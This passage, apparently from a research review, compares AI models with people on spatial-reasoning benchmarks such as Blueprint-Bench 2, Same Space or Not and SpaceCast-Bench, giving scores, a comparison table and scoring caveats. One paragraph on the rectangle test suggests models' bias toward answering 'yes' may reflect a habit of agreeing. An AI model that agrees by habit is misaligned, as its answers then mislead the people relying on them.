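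Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* provides the clearest recent case of a model matching human performance. A model sees about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan, for 50 apartments in a row. The score compares which rooms connect to which, with 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one. By late October 2026 the leaderboard covered 34 models. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544, Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.497. Scores have risen quickly from Claude Opus 4.8's 0.145 and Claude Opus 5's 0.304.

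The human figure comes from only 12 of the apartments. The scoring treats a plan and its mirror image as equal, so a model that always swapped left and right would lose no points. Models also keep notes from one apartment to the next, including notes on common layouts, so a good layout prior helps.

In *Same Space or Not* (SSoN, 2026), a test from Princeton, a model sees four views of a room and has to find the one that contradicts the others. The researchers create the contradiction by altering the 3D scene behind that view. People scored 83.3% and the best model 39.7%, according to 杨 (2026), in *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准*, a news report that doesn't name the models. Most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and nearly 30% of the explanations given for correct answers were unsound. Supplying the true camera positions raised scores, but they stayed under 50%. Fine-tuning on the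 task nearly doubled accuracy in rooms the model hadn't seen.

Two further tests from the autumn of 2026 also compare models with people.

| Test | Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs, Blueprint-Bench 2 | Draw a floor plan from photographs | 0.586 | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| *Same Space or Not* | Find the view that contradicts the others | 83.3% | 39.7% |
| *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) | Say how objects will lie after a described change | 87.2% | 58.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
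| *Do MLLMs Have Human-Like Spatial Commonsense?* (2026) | Judge whether a black rectangle hides a named object | 99.4% | 94.3% (GPT-5.6-Terra) |

None of the four involves dialogue, and none measures how far language priors determine the answers. The rectangle test comes closest. Its models wrongly answered "yes" in 39.28% of cases where the object wasn't behind the rectangle, and wrongly answered "no" in only 5.93% of cases where it was. This bias toward "yes" could come from a habit of agreeing as easily as from an expectation about the scene.

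The table also doesn't show the gap for today's strongest models. *SpaceCast-Bench* covered 21 models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of them, scores only 0.336 on Blueprint-Bench 2.

The *SpaceCast-Bench* results count against specialised training. Six models fine-tuned for spatial tasks scored 25.7% to 29.1%, about the same as guessing (25.9%) and below every general model. On questions about objects that move together, such as a cup standing on a book, the general model Qwen3.7-Plus scored 80.4%, while the specialised models SenseNova-SI and SpatialLadder scored 13.4% and 9.3%, according to 雷峰网's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*. Model size may explain some of the gap, since several specialised models are small. But on SpatiaLab, where Sultan and colleagues tested models of equal size, SpatialLadder-3B scored 35.28% and the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 41.43%.

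*SpaceCast-Bench* also gave the models each object's position, size and orientation as text. Closed models gained 30.7 points on average, and general open models gained 10.9. The closed models could evidently work with positions given as text, so much of their trouble on this test came from extracting the layout from photographs. The open models' smaller gain suggests that many of them also had difficulty using the layout.
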